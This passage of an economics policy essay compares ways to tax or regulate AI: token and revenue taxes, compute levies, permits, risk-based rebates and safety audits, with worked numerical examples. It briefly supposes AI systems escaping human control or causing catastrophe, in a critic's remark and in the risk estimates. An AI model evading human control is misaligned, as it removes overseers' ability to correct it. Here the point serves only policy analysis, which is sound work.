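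Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumer chatbots but exempt AI that companies use in manufacturing or research. If a furniture maker uses $20 worth of AI to design a $500 table and the sales tax is 10%, the buyer pays $50 in tax on a price that already includes the cost of the AI. A separate 10% tax on the maker's AI would add $2 to its costs, and if the maker raised its price to match, the buyer would pay sales tax on that $2 as well. In a long supply chain, these taxes on taxes accumulate. The maker might also return to an older method that wastes more wood if the tax made the AI cost more than the wood it saved. The exemption follows from a 1971 theorem by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that, under certain conditions, governments shouldn't tax what firms use in production.

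Value-added taxes already work this way, since firms get back the tax they pay on their purchases. Korinek and Lockwood would collect a token tax through the same system. The United States has no federal value-added tax, so Congress would have to either build a system for separating business customers from consumers or rely on state sales taxes.

### Why Korinek and Lockwood postpone compute taxes

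Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, AI does more and more of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces, so taxes on consumption can pay for government. In the second, AI systems also use much of the output themselves, building data centers and power plants to build more of them. Little of this activity leads to anything people buy, so a sales tax would miss it. Korinek and Lockwood think taxes on compute and other AI capital should become the main source of revenue only in this second stage.

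They compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree. Suppose AI systems own $100 billion of capital, which grows to $120 billion in a year after their own spending. A 4% tax on the total raises $4.8 billion and leaves $115.2 billion, so next year's revenue will be about 15% higher. An 11% tax raises $13.2 billion but leaves $106.8 billion, so revenue grows by about 7%. In the simplest version of the model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at about 4%. If people are less willing to wait for later gains, the best rate in a fast-growing economy rises to about 11%.

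Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that the second stage would work as described. If AI systems have escaped human control, he asks why they would let anyone tax them. If people are still in charge, he worries less about the cost of taxing capital, because some lost investment would matter little in a very rich economy and taxing the owners of AI could help the public see the economic system as legitimate. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits, even though standard theory advises against much of this.

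The timetable also suits only a tax meant to raise revenue. A levy meant to lower the risk of losing control of AI would have to start before developers built systems that could escape human control. By the time those systems were absorbing much of the world's output, developers would already have taken the risk the levy was meant to discourage.

### Compute as an ingredient in everything else

Albrecht reaches a similar conclusion about compute taxes by considering who would bear the cost. Drug discovery, medical imaging, logistics and customer service already use compute. If a government taxes the chip-hours used to train a model, every company that uses the model may pay more, and so may its customers.

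Albrecht compares a tax on compute to a tariff, saying that a 10% tariff on imported car parts can become a 30% effective tax on the finished car. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect on prices. If compute makes up 5% of the cost of developing a drug, a 10% tax on compute adds 0.5% to the total. The tax compounds only if the government charges it again at later stages or companies add a markup to it. The larger loss may come from work that companies no longer do. A laboratory that would have screened ten million molecules might screen eight million and miss a useful one.

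Albrecht also argues that compute might deserve a subsidy, if its benefits to outsiders exceed its harms. Chipmakers get better at making chips by making more of them, and people invent uses for AI that earn nothing for the companies that made it possible. He doesn't press the point, because the learning may stay inside Nvidia and because he distrusts claims about external effects in either direction. Even if he is right about the benefits, they come mostly from widespread use of compute, so a government could subsidize ordinary computing and still charge for the few training runs large enough to produce a new frontier model.

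Albrecht's argument also counts against most deployment levies. A drug company that buys AI through an API faces higher costs whether the government taxes its supplier's chips, tokens or revenue. Only a levy that exempts business customers avoids this, and Albrecht says such a levy is simply a sales tax or value-added tax on AI services.

### A token tax collected where people use AI

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) turn Korinek and Lockwood's advice into a more detailed plan. They would charge AI companies a percentage of what they bill for tokens. At a rate of 10%, a company that bills a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The company that supplies the computing power would check the token count and report the amount due. Sales to businesses would be exempt, as would AI companies with revenue below a threshold.

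The tax rate per token would vary by model and language, because the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. If a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 40 in Amharic, then at a single rate the Amharic speaker would pay twice as much tax to say the same thing, on top of a bill that was already twice as high.

The token tax would appeal to poorer countries mainly because the country where the customer is billed collects the money. Chips and data centers are concentrated in a few rich countries, so only those countries could collect much from a tax on compute. If people in Argentina spent $200 million a year on AI subscriptions hosted in Texas, a 10% token tax would give Argentina $20 million, and the AI company couldn't avoid it by moving its servers. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the United States might retaliate, as it threatened to do with tariffs when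 European countries introduced digital services taxes. They suggest that groups of countries act together.

The levy could also raise less than hoped because a percentage of the bill collects nothing from free chatbots, which are probably most popular where people have the least to spend. The business exemption removes much of the remaining revenue, so a country whose main buyers of AI were banks and call centers would collect little.

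Irwin and colleagues also argue for a token tax over a tax on operations, but their argument doesn't fit the tax they propose. They imagine that engineers halve the number of operations a model needs to write 1,000 tokens. The model can still replace as much human work as before, yet a tax on operations falls by half, while they say a token tax stays the same. That would be true of a fixed charge per token, but their tax is a percentage of the price, so it would also fall if the developer passed on the savings.

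Token taxes are meant to limit economic damage, mainly lost tax revenue, stagnant wages and inequality between countries. In an October 2026 INET Oxford talk, *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*, Irwin presented them as a way to keep AI from concentrating power. The tax does not depend on how dangerous a model is in either case.

### What each deployment levy leaves out

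Prominent supporters of taxing deployment favor different taxes. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that Bill Gates favors a tax on tokens and robots, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay a 10% tax on its token use. The table shows which activities would be taxed under a fixed charge per token, a percentage tax on AI revenue, and a consumption tax that exempts businesses.

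| Activity | Fixed charge per token | Percentage of revenue | Consumption tax with business exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consumer pays for a chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A consumer uses a free chatbot | Yes | Only if advertising income counts | No |
| An insurer buys AI through an API | Yes | Yes | No |
| A developer uses its own model internally | Only if unsold tokens count | No | No |
| A company runs an open-weight model on its own servers | Only if the company must report its tokens | No | No |
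| A developer trains a model and never releases it | Only if tokens generated in training count | No | No |

A fixed charge per token can cover the most activity, but only if the law requires companies to count tokens they never sell. A revenue tax is easier to collect because companies already report their sales. It also takes more from expensive services, but it misses any use that isn't sold.

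Casar's bill closes some of these gaps, including part of the one for open-weight models. In his op-ed, he went further and proposed measuring the computing power used to train and run models as well as the tokens, to keep companies from manipulating the token count. That would have made the tax partly an input levy. PRIA's summary of the bill lists no charge on compute, and it lists exclusions for some research and nonprofit uses.

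### Whether a corrective levy should exempt businesses

Casar would treat businesses in the opposite way from Korinek and Lockwood. In The American Prospect, he proposed charging big corporations a higher rate than individuals, and he saw their slower adoption of AI as partly a benefit. He wants to protect jobs, while Korinek and Lockwood want to raise money with the least loss of production. But Korinek and Lockwood describe work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that gives Casar some support. When it is costly to help displaced workers through taxes and benefits, a tax that discourages labor-replacing technology can be worth the lost output, and similar reasoning applies to taxes on compute or tokens. This argument no longer holds once AI has made most labor nearly worthless, because few jobs are then left to protect.

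A general exemption for businesses is hard to defend for other external harms. It would exempt the smoky factory in Pigou's example. A carbon tax with the same exemption would leave out power stations and cement works and charge mainly households. Taxing the finished product wouldn't make up for the exemption. Suppose two biotechnology companies each sell an enzyme for $1,000. One keeps its AI design tool in a secure laboratory. The other has a tool that could help someone design a pathogen, and protects it with only a weak password. A 10% sales tax adds $100 to the price of either enzyme, so neither company can reduce the tax by being careful.

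Companies are also the main users of AI in some of the riskiest settings, such as biological design and agents that can change the software on a corporate network. AI developers also use models to build more capable ones. Korinek and Lockwood advise exempting AI development from compute taxes. That is reasonable for a tax meant to raise money without slowing investment, but people worried about catastrophe think AI development is the activity that most needs a charge.

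There is a case for charging businesses less than anonymous users. A company usually has assets, a reputation and perhaps a license to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit already makes it account for some of the harm it might do. That could justify a lower rate for small, traceable harms, but not a rate of zero. The argument is weak for a catastrophe that would cost far more than the company owns.

But removing the exemption wouldn't by itself turn a revenue tax into a corrective one. Suppose a scammer has a model write 10,000 emails of 500 tokens each, at a price of $2 per million tokens. The emails cost $10 to write, and Casar's tax at its starting rates would add 30 cents. If the emails do $1,000 of harm, a levy equal to that harm would be $200 per million tokens, or 100 times the price. A hospital using the same model to summarize patients' notes would pay that rate too, unless the law distinguished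 between the two uses.

A government could keep the business exemption in a tax meant to raise revenue and add a separate charge on harmful uses, with no exemption. Korinek and Lockwood's framework allows this, since they list taxing external harms among the standard lessons of tax theory. But to set the charge, someone would have to know what each customer was doing, and a scammer's request for a polite payment reminder can look exactly like one from an honest company.

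## The case for charging measured risk, or using permits, instead

Suppose two developers each use 10²⁷ operations to train a model, and each earns $100 billion from it. One tests its model for dangerous abilities, guards the parameters and monitors how its own staff use it. The other does none of this. Both would owe the same amount under a levy on either compute or revenue, even if the second developer's model were ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe. A government that finds both proxies too crude could try to charge for the risk itself, or limit risky activity through permits and approvals.

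Environmental taxes have the same weakness. *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry* (Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf, 1999) explains that a tax on pollution leads firms to make each unit more cleanly and, by raising prices, leads customers to buy fewer units. A tax on the industry's output has only the second effect, and in the paper's model it achieves less than half the benefit of a pollution tax. A survey of actual taxes in the paper found few, if any, that fell precisely on pollution. A US tax on chemicals associated with contaminated sites, for instance, gave companies no reason to avoid spills.

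A carbon tax on fuel comes much closer, because nearly all the carbon in a fuel enters the air when someone burns it. Compute is more like the chemicals, since the danger depends partly on how carefully a developer handles the models it trains.

### From a probability to a tax rate

A corrective levy on catastrophic risk needs two estimates:

Levy per unit = rise in the probability of catastrophe per unit of activity × loss if the catastrophe happens

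Suppose, as an invented example, that an extra 10²⁷ operations of training add 0.01 percentage points (1 in 10,000) to the probability of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. The expected harm is $10 billion. Spread over those operations, that is $10 per 10¹⁸ operations. If the model earns $100 billion, a 10% tax on revenue would raise the same amount.

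Compute itself costs much less than $10 for 10¹⁸ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A developer that achieves 40% of that speed gets about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, at roughly $2 per 10¹⁸. The newer B200 is more than twice as fast, but EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts its rental price at $9.52 an hour, or about $3 per 10¹⁸. The levy would therefore be three to five times the price of the compute. The table uses the $2 figure and shows the effect of a probability ten times lower or higher.

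| Added probability of catastrophe | Expected harm | Levy per 10¹⁸ operations | Levy compared with price of compute | Tax on $100 billion of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 percentage points | $1 billion | $1 | Half | 1% |
| 0.01 percentage points | $10 billion | $10 | 5 times | 10% |
| 0.1 percentage points | $100 billion | $100 | 50 times | 100% |

A developer could afford the lowest rates, but the highest would take everything the model earned, effectively banning it. The size of the loss is just as uncertain as the probability. If a catastrophe killed all eight billion people, and the government valued each life at only $1 million, the loss would be $8 quadrillion and every rate in the table would be 80 times higher.

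The tax rate on revenue also depends on how well the model sells. If the same model earned $10 billion, the government would need a rate of 100% to collect the expected harm.

### When developers are more optimistic than regulators

A government could avoid estimating the probability of harm by billing the developer after harm occurs. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this fails when developers and regulators disagree about the danger. Even the field's pioneers often disagree about it. Among winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the threats from AI, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton dismiss these concerns as overblown.

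Their model has one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its AI to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. In the second, the developer uses what it has learned to decide whether to release the AI or withdraw it. Harm to outsiders grows with the number of users. The developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator, who can't observe what the developer believes.

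As an illustration, suppose 100 million people would each pay $10 for a new model, which is either harmless or does $100 of harm to outsiders per user. The regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is harmless, so it expects $80 of harm per user. The developer thinks the chance is 95%, so it expects $5 of harm per user.

If the government taxes harm only after it occurs, the developer expects to pay $5 of the $10 it earns from each user, so it releases the model to everyone. The regulator would expect that release to cause $8 billion of harm and bring $1 billion of benefits. If the model proved harmful, the tax would be $10 billion, ten times what the developer had earned and perhaps more than it could pay. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a tax on actual harm works perfectly if the developer shares the regulator's beliefs and can pay in full.

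The government could instead charge the expected harm in advance, at $80 per user. That would stop the developer from releasing an untested model, but it wouldn't lead to the right amount of testing. A test might be worthwhile because a harmless model would be worth $1 billion. Each test user costs a net $70, which is $80 of expected harm minus the $10 the user gains. Suppose the chance of learning whether the model is harmless rises with the square root of the number of test users and reaches certainty at 20 million. The regulator, who doubts that the model is harmless, would test it on about 100,000 people. The developer would lose the same $70 on each test user but is nearly sure the model is harmless, so it would test on about 2.3 million.

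To bring the test down to 100,000 people, the government would have to charge this developer about $340 per test user. A developer that shared the regulator's doubts should pay only $80, so every developer would claim to share those doubts. If the government instead set one rate for all developers, some would test on too many people and others on too few.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a rule with two stages:

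1. The regulator allows immediate release if the expected harm is low enough. Otherwise, it limits the number of people on whom the developer can test the model.
2. After the test, the regulator either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model.

In the example, the regulator would limit the test to 100,000 users. Any developer at least as optimistic as the regulator would want to use the whole allowance, so the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. The rule also works when a developer's liability is limited. A tax that took all the revenue of any developer that exceeded the limit could produce the same result, but it would effectively be a limit.

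The rule gives the best outcome according to the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic, it will block useful models, and the rule won't correct the mistake. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that taxes on actual harm work well when developers know much more than regulators, the two mostly agree, and the authorities can enforce payment. They also note that the economist Joshua Gans showed that taxes set in advance can achieve the best outcome in a different model of uncertain harm. Their own result depends on developers privately holding different beliefs.

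#### What a test can reveal

Regulators already use limited trials elsewhere. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced a "regulatory sandbox" in 2015, which lets firms test financial products on a small number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. The EU's AI Act provides for sandboxes too. Guerreiro and colleagues also point to Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic voluntarily restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before a wider release.

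Limited trials are better at revealing frequent harms than rare ones. If 100,000 people try a voice-cloning service and some use it for fraud, the regulator will probably find out. But a trial of a model will almost certainly pass without a catastrophe whether the chance of the model causing one is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. Testers would have to look for dangerous abilities directly, for example by having experts try to get the model to help design a pathogen.

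A trial with users also comes after training, which may be too late to prevent harm from a developer's internal use of the model. A rule meant to prevent that harm would require approval before training, when there is less evidence.

When release is irreversible, as with an open-weight model, the two-stage rule becomes a single decision. The regulator allows the release only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm.

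### Why permits may suit harm that rises steeply

A permit system limits the amount of an activity and lets the price adjust, while a tax sets the price and lets the amount adjust. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out in 1974 when each is better, assuming that firms know their own costs and the government doesn't. An earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) summarizes his result. Limits are preferable when marginal costs are flatter than marginal benefits, because a small error in the price then causes a large error in the quantity. For AI, the benefit of control is the harm it prevents, and the cost is what developers give up.

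Suppose the most valuable frontier training run in a given year is worth $19 billion to its developer and each further run is worth $1 billion less, so that the tenth is worth $10 billion and the eleventh $9 billion. The government wants ten runs, so it sets a levy of $9.5 billion on each. Then an unexpected discovery makes every run worth $3 billion more, and developers carry out 13. If the government had issued ten permits instead, there would still be ten runs, and the price of a permit would have risen above $12 billion.

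The three extra runs are worth $33 billion to developers. If each does $9.5 billion of expected harm, like the others, society gains $4.5 billion from them, so the levy is the better choice. But if each run after the tenth does $50 billion of expected harm, society loses $117 billion.

Weitzman's argument therefore favors a tax on fraud, since the thousandth scam email probably does about as much harm as the first. Catastrophic risk might rise much more steeply, if models become dangerous once they reach a certain level of ability. A limit is most useful when officials know roughly where that level is. If they set the limit too high, developers with permits can still reach the dangerous level, and if they set it too low, they block useful work. They would also have to keep lowering the limit, like a tax threshold, as training became more efficient.

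Permits are also more practical for frontier AI than for carbon emissions, because only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model. A tax has an obvious advantage for carbon, since no agency could review the plans of millions of drivers and factories. With so few frontier developers, a government could examine each application and attach conditions, such as securing the model's parameters.

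Safety conditions on permits would be important if developers could trade permits or buy them at auction. A developer that thinks the risk is negligible expects to pay little for any harm it does, so it can bid more than an equally skilled competitor that takes the risk seriously. Without safety conditions, an auction could give the permits to the developers least concerned about risk.

### What the AI cap-and-trade proposal would limit

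In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a detailed permit system, but for a different purpose. They want to make AI more efficient, reduce emissions and help academics and small companies compete. They would issue annual allowances for the power that companies use to run models for consumers. They leave out training because they think a cap on all computing for AI development would be harsh, unrealistic and damaging to research.

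The government would give each company its allowances for free, using a formula borrowed from carbon markets:

Allowances = operations performed × benchmark power per operation × assistance factor

The assistance factor is normally 1, but the government could raise it for companies that use clean energy or lower it for those that break the rules. A company that used 10% less power per operation than the benchmark would have a tenth of its allowances left over, which it could sell or save for a later year. One that used more would have to buy extra allowances or pay a heavy penalty.

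Bornstein and Bedi also model how much computing a company would choose to do. Without allowances, it uses x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) operations, where a is the cost of an operation and k describes how quickly more computing improves the model's performance. With allowances, each operation also uses up an allowance the company could have sold at price b, so it uses x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)). If k is 1 and b is three times a, the company does half as much computing.

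That result is based on a fixed number of allowances per company, but the formula gives more allowances to companies that perform more operations. If a company doubled its operations and the government updated its allocation, the company would get twice as many allowances. The total number of allowances would then grow with the industry, unless the government tightened the benchmark fast enough to offset the growth. The scheme is therefore closer to an efficiency standard than to a fixed limit on AI use.

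Bornstein and Bedi's permit system would also do little about catastrophic risk. They deliberately leave out training, so a developer could train a model of any size without an allowance. More efficient chips would then let the developer run more copies of a dangerous model on the same power. A permit system meant to prevent catastrophe would have to cover training.

### A standard charge with a rebate for low risk

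Governments could also start every developer on a standard charge, set using a simple tax base, and reduce it for those that show their risk is lower. Sweden did something similar with air pollution in the 1990s, as Fullerton and colleagues describe.

Sweden charged large producers of heat and power about 40 kronor per kilogram of nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that contribute to smog. Producers with measuring equipment paid for their actual emissions. For the others, officials assumed an emission rate per unit of fuel energy that was higher than a typical plant's. A plant that emitted less than the assumed rate could therefore save money by installing a meter.

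The government then returned the money to producers in proportion to the energy they generated. Suppose two plants generate the same amount of energy, but one emits 100 tonnes of nitrogen oxides and the other 300. The first pays 4 million kronor, the second pays 12 million, and each gets 8 million back. The cleaner plant gains 4 million and the dirtier one loses 4 million.

Sweden's sulfur tax is closer to an input levy on AI. Sweden taxed the sulfur in oil, coal and peat, which is easy to measure before anyone burns the fuel. The tax alone would have given a power station no reason to clean its exhaust gases. Sweden therefore refunded it to firms that showed they had made large cuts in sulfur dioxide emissions by using technologies such as flue gas cleaning.

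A version for AI could charge $10 per 10¹⁸ operations of training, based on a pessimistic estimate of the risk. A developer that proved its model was half as risky as assumed would get half the charge back, which would be $5 billion on a run of 10²⁷ operations. The developer would have to supply the evidence, and officials wouldn't need to know what it privately believed. The rebate would also reward safety work, which a flat charge doesn't do.

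Returning all the money to the industry, as Sweden did with its charge on nitrogen oxide emissions, would be harder to justify. If the government shared it out according to revenue, developers with less risk than average for their size would gain, and the industry as a whole would pay nothing. This could make AI safer without making it more expensive. But many supporters of an input levy want to slow the growth of frontier training, and this would do little to achieve that.

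Bornstein and Bedi briefly suggest a refundable deposit, which a developer would get back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. This could work for harms that show up quickly and often, but it would be too weak for catastrophes. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $10 billion, but a developer that deposits $1 billion expects to lose only $100,000. For the expected loss to equal the expected harm, the deposit would have to be $100 trillion, the full cost of the catastrophe.

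### Whether audits could provide the evidence

Nobody has an instrument that measures the probability of a catastrophe the way a meter measures emissions of nitrogen oxides. An auditor can, however, check whether a developer tests for dangerous abilities, protects its model's parameters and monitors internal use. A rebate based on those checks would resemble a German charge on water pollution that Fullerton and colleagues describe. Firms paid 75% less if they showed they met certain technology standards, which made the charge partly a tax on old equipment. An AI rebate would reward approved precautions, and the government would have to guess how much each one reduced the risk.

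The six companies that signed a White House accord on AI in September are about to start such audits. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By the same date, they are to form internal teams to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

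These commitments are voluntary, and the accord sets no deadline for the audits, so a tax office would have no results to use on December 31. It also couldn't assume that two favorable reports meant the same thing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could agree to examine only a few safeguards, or assess controls that its firm had helped to design. Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but a rebate would make the gaps she describes much more serious, because a developer would have a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor if a favorable report were worth $5 billion.

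A government could reduce that problem by assigning the auditors itself and paying them out of the levy. It would also need a common set of tests, access to models that developers use only internally, and repeat audits when a model changes. Private companies are beginning to offer some of this. Desai describes a new service, from an accountants' association and an AI certification company, that examines a firm's controls and runs technical tests on its AI agents every quarter.

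The standard charge could start before any of this was ready. Developers without an acceptable audit would pay the full rate, like Swedish plants without a meter, so they would have a reason to help develop audits that the government would accept. The first audits might be more useful for approving models than for calculating rebates, because a regulator approving a release needs to know only whether the risk is below a limit, while a tax office needs a specific number. On a run of 10²⁷ operations, the difference between 0.01 and 0.001 percentage points of risk would be worth $9 billion.

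## Whether optimal tax theory rules out taxing an input that carries risk

Economists who oppose a compute tax often rely on a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. According to the theorem, governments shouldn't raise revenue by taxing what firms buy from one another. Korinek and Lockwood use it to argue for exempting businesses, and Albrecht considers it the most important result in optimal tax theory. Whether the theorem also counts against a corrective levy depends on its assumptions about harm.

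### The production efficiency theorem

An economy has production efficiency when no rearrangement of inputs among firms could yield more output. Diamond and Mirrlees proved in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* that a government should generally preserve this efficiency, even if it has to raise money through taxes that distort what people buy and how much they work. It should therefore tax sales to consumers but not intermediate goods, which firms use to make other things.

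Suppose an advertising agency can produce a campaign in two ways:

| | Mostly compute | Mostly staff |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Staff time | $40,000 | $90,000 |
| Total cost without a tax | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| Total cost with a 50% tax on compute | $130,000 | $120,000 |

With the compute tax, the agency switches to the method that uses more staff and, in a competitive market, charges $120,000, of which the government collects $10,000. If the government had instead charged $20,000 on each finished campaign, the client would still have paid $120,000, but the agency would have kept the cheaper method and the government would have collected $10,000 more. The compute tax therefore wastes $10,000 of resources on each campaign.

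To prove the general result, Diamond and Mirrlees suppose that a government has set the best taxes it can and that the economy still produces less than it could. The government could then pay everyone a slightly larger flat subsidy. People would buy a little more, firms could produce the extra, and everyone would be better off, so the original taxes can't have been the best.

The proof assumes firms take prices as given and earn no pure profit, or that the government collects any profit they make. It also assumes the government can tax every consumer good at any rate it likes. Neither assumption quite fits AI, since Nvidia is very profitable and a sales tax raises nothing from a free chatbot. But the theorem is fairly robust. Later economists found it can hold even when shareholders keep some profits, and Diamond and Mirrlees considered goods that are hard to tax. They would treat subsistence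 farming, for example, as part of the consumer sector, so a government could tax fertilizer sold to a subsistence farm but not fertilizer sold to a commercial grower. By the same reasoning, it could tax a chip sold to someone who runs a free model at home.

Albrecht accepts that real governments also don't start from the best possible taxes. He cites Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, who points out that a US company with 1,000 workers pays more tax than one that earns the same revenue with 1,000 machines. Albrecht would fix that imbalance directly before adding a new tax on the machines.

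The proof assumes that producers do no external harm to consumers, which is crucial for a corrective levy. It treats people's welfare as depending only on what they consume. If a factory's smoke or a developer's model can hurt people directly, getting more output from the same inputs isn't always an improvement. Korinek and Lockwood set such harms aside in their first footnote. Albrecht also cites the Chamley–Judd result that governments shouldn't tax capital, but that result also concerns raising revenue when investment doesn't harm outsiders.

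### When harm depends on compute

Suppose a company uses compute C and labor L to produce output F(C, L), which it sells at price p. Compute costs w per unit. The company keeps buying compute until the last unit brings in just enough revenue to pay for itself:

p × F_C = w

Here F_C is the extra output from one more unit of compute. If compute also does harm H(C) to outsiders, a planner who cared about everyone would add the harm from the last unit, H′(C), to its cost:

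p × F_C = w + H′(C)

A levy of H′(C) on each unit of compute gives the company the same condition as the planner. The company would already hire the right amount of labor for any given amount of compute, so the government doesn't need a corrective tax on labor.

The levy has to match the marginal harm at the level of compute the planner would choose, which may be well below the current level. Suppose another unit of compute is worth $100 to a company, minus $1 for every unit it already uses, and the price is $40. The company buys 60 units. If the marginal harm is 50 cents times the number of units in use, it is $30 at 60 units. But a levy of $30 would cut purchases to 30 units, which is too few. The right levy is $20, which leads the company to buy 40 units, where the marginal harm is also $20.

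Such a levy is consistent with production efficiency once harm counts as a cost. Suppose each dollar the advertising agency spends on compute does 50 cents of harm. The campaign made mostly with compute then costs society $130,000, and the one made mostly by staff costs $120,000. The 50% tax still leads the agency to switch to the campaign made mostly by staff, but the switch now saves $10,000 instead of wasting it. The $20,000 charge on finished campaigns was the better way to raise revenue, but it would leave the agency using the more harmful method. If the government also needed money, it could tax finished campaigns as well as compute.

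The planner's condition also assumes that the company's gain from extra compute is a gain to society. For a frontier developer, some of that gain may be a rival's loss. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models AI labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy everything they stand to gain. In one illustrative scenario, three labs race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common limit on the share of compute they devote to research.

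A levy could make each lab bear the full risk to all the labs but leave the contest in place. Its effect can be roughly estimated from Gan's figures. If racing at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, the levy would close more than 60% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit. If the chance is 25%, it would close about 80%. Closing the rest would require a levy greater than the harm the labs do to one another, because each would still gain by beating its rivals. Gan doesn't count losses to anyone outside the labs, which would justify a higher levy.

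### When harm depends on output

Some harm depends on how much a company produces, regardless of how it does so. If Q is the company's output and H(Q) is the harm, the planner subtracts the marginal harm from the value of each unit:

(p − H′(Q)) × F_C = w

The same adjustment applies to labor. The right levy is a deployment levy equal to the marginal harm, H′(Q), per unit of output. If every advertising campaign does $20,000 of harm by misleading people, however the agency makes it, the right charge is $20,000 per campaign. A 50% tax on compute would raise the price of a campaign by the same amount, but it would also lead the agency to use the more expensive method without making any campaign less misleading.

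An input levy could have the same effect as an output levy only if it fell on all inputs at the same rate. If a product sells for $10 and does $2 of harm, a $2 levy leaves the company with $8 to spend on inputs. A 25% tax on everything it uses, including labor, would do the same. Taxing compute alone would encourage the company to replace compute with other inputs, which would not reduce the harm.

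### When safety effort reduces harm

If harm H(C, s) depends on both compute C and safety effort s, the planner increases spending on safety until the last dollar prevents one dollar of harm. But a developer that pays a levy of t per unit of compute owes t × C regardless of its safety effort. The levy may lead the developer to use less compute, but it gives the developer no reason to use that compute more safely.

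*Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell 2010) analyzes this problem using examples such as oil tankers. A tax on the amount of oil shipped doesn't reward an owner for training the crew or installing sonar. Suppose, similarly, that each training run causes $10 million in expected harm, and that $2 million in precautions would reduce this to $4 million. The precautions are worthwhile, but a developer that pays a flat levy per run will skip them because they don't lower its tax.

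In Shavell's model, the best flat levy equals the harm done without precautions, which is $10 million in this example. Developers would then give up runs that bring in $8 million, even though these would be worth carrying out safely, and would carry out runs worth more than $10 million without precautions. A $4 million levy, set on the assumption that developers will be careful, would be worse, because they would still skip the precautions and would also carry out runs worth $5 million that do $10 million of harm.

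Legal liability does reward care. If victims have a 50% chance of suing successfully, the precautions save the developer $3 million in expected damages, which is more than they cost. Shavell recommends full liability, plus a levy for the share of harm that liability doesn't cover, which here would be $2 million per run. If the chance of a successful suit is only 10%, the precautions save $600,000 and the developer skips them. Liability gives a similarly weak reason for care when a catastrophe would cost far more than the developer owns. A compute levy aimed at catastrophe therefore needs to be combined with something that rewards precautions, such as a rebate or a safety rule.

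The US taxes on chemicals associated with contaminated sites ignored precautions in the same way. Fullerton (1996), in *Why Have Separate Environmental Taxes?*, explains that Congress set the rates to raise a fixed sum for cleaning up old sites, a cost unrelated to the harm from using more chemicals. Fullerton warns that such taxes may push firms away from efficient production methods without discouraging pollution. Diamond and Mirrlees object to input taxes because they cause this inefficiency, and here no reduction in harm would offset it.

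A levy on all compute may discourage safety work. Gan points out that safety research uses the same chips as capability research and customer service, so the levy would make all three more expensive.

### Whether the benefits of compute justify a subsidy

Albrecht's suggestion that compute might deserve a subsidy fits easily into this framework. If B(C) is the benefit to outsiders, the right levy becomes:

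Levy per unit = H′(C) − B′(C)

If one more unit of compute does $20 of harm and brings outsiders $5 of benefits, the levy should be $15. If the benefits are $30, the government should pay a $10 subsidy.

Besides chipmakers' learning, Albrecht points to AI's role as a general-purpose technology. Economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg used this term in 1995 for technologies, such as electricity, that spread across the economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. Customers of such a technology help lower costs for later buyers but aren't paid for it.

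The formula is correct, but it gives a single rate for all compute only if the harm and the benefits come from the same units of compute. If the benefits come mostly from widespread use and the harm mostly from frontier training, the optimal rates for use and training differ. Companies that run models would pay a tax on all compute directly, while a levy on large training runs would affect them only through the price and quality of those models.

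Spillovers can also do harm. If a developer discovers a cheaper way to train models and other companies copy it, a hospital may get a better diagnostic tool, but someone else may be able to afford a dangerous model. A government would have to count both effects.

Albrecht's distrust of claims about external effects does not by itself justify a tax rate of zero, because a zero rate also assumes that the harm and the benefits roughly cancel out. A zero rate makes sense when the likely difference between them is too small to justify the cost of running a tax or subsidy. It is harder to defend for a training run that officials think could contribute to a catastrophe, unless another policy already deals with the risk.

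### What a government loses by taxing a proxy

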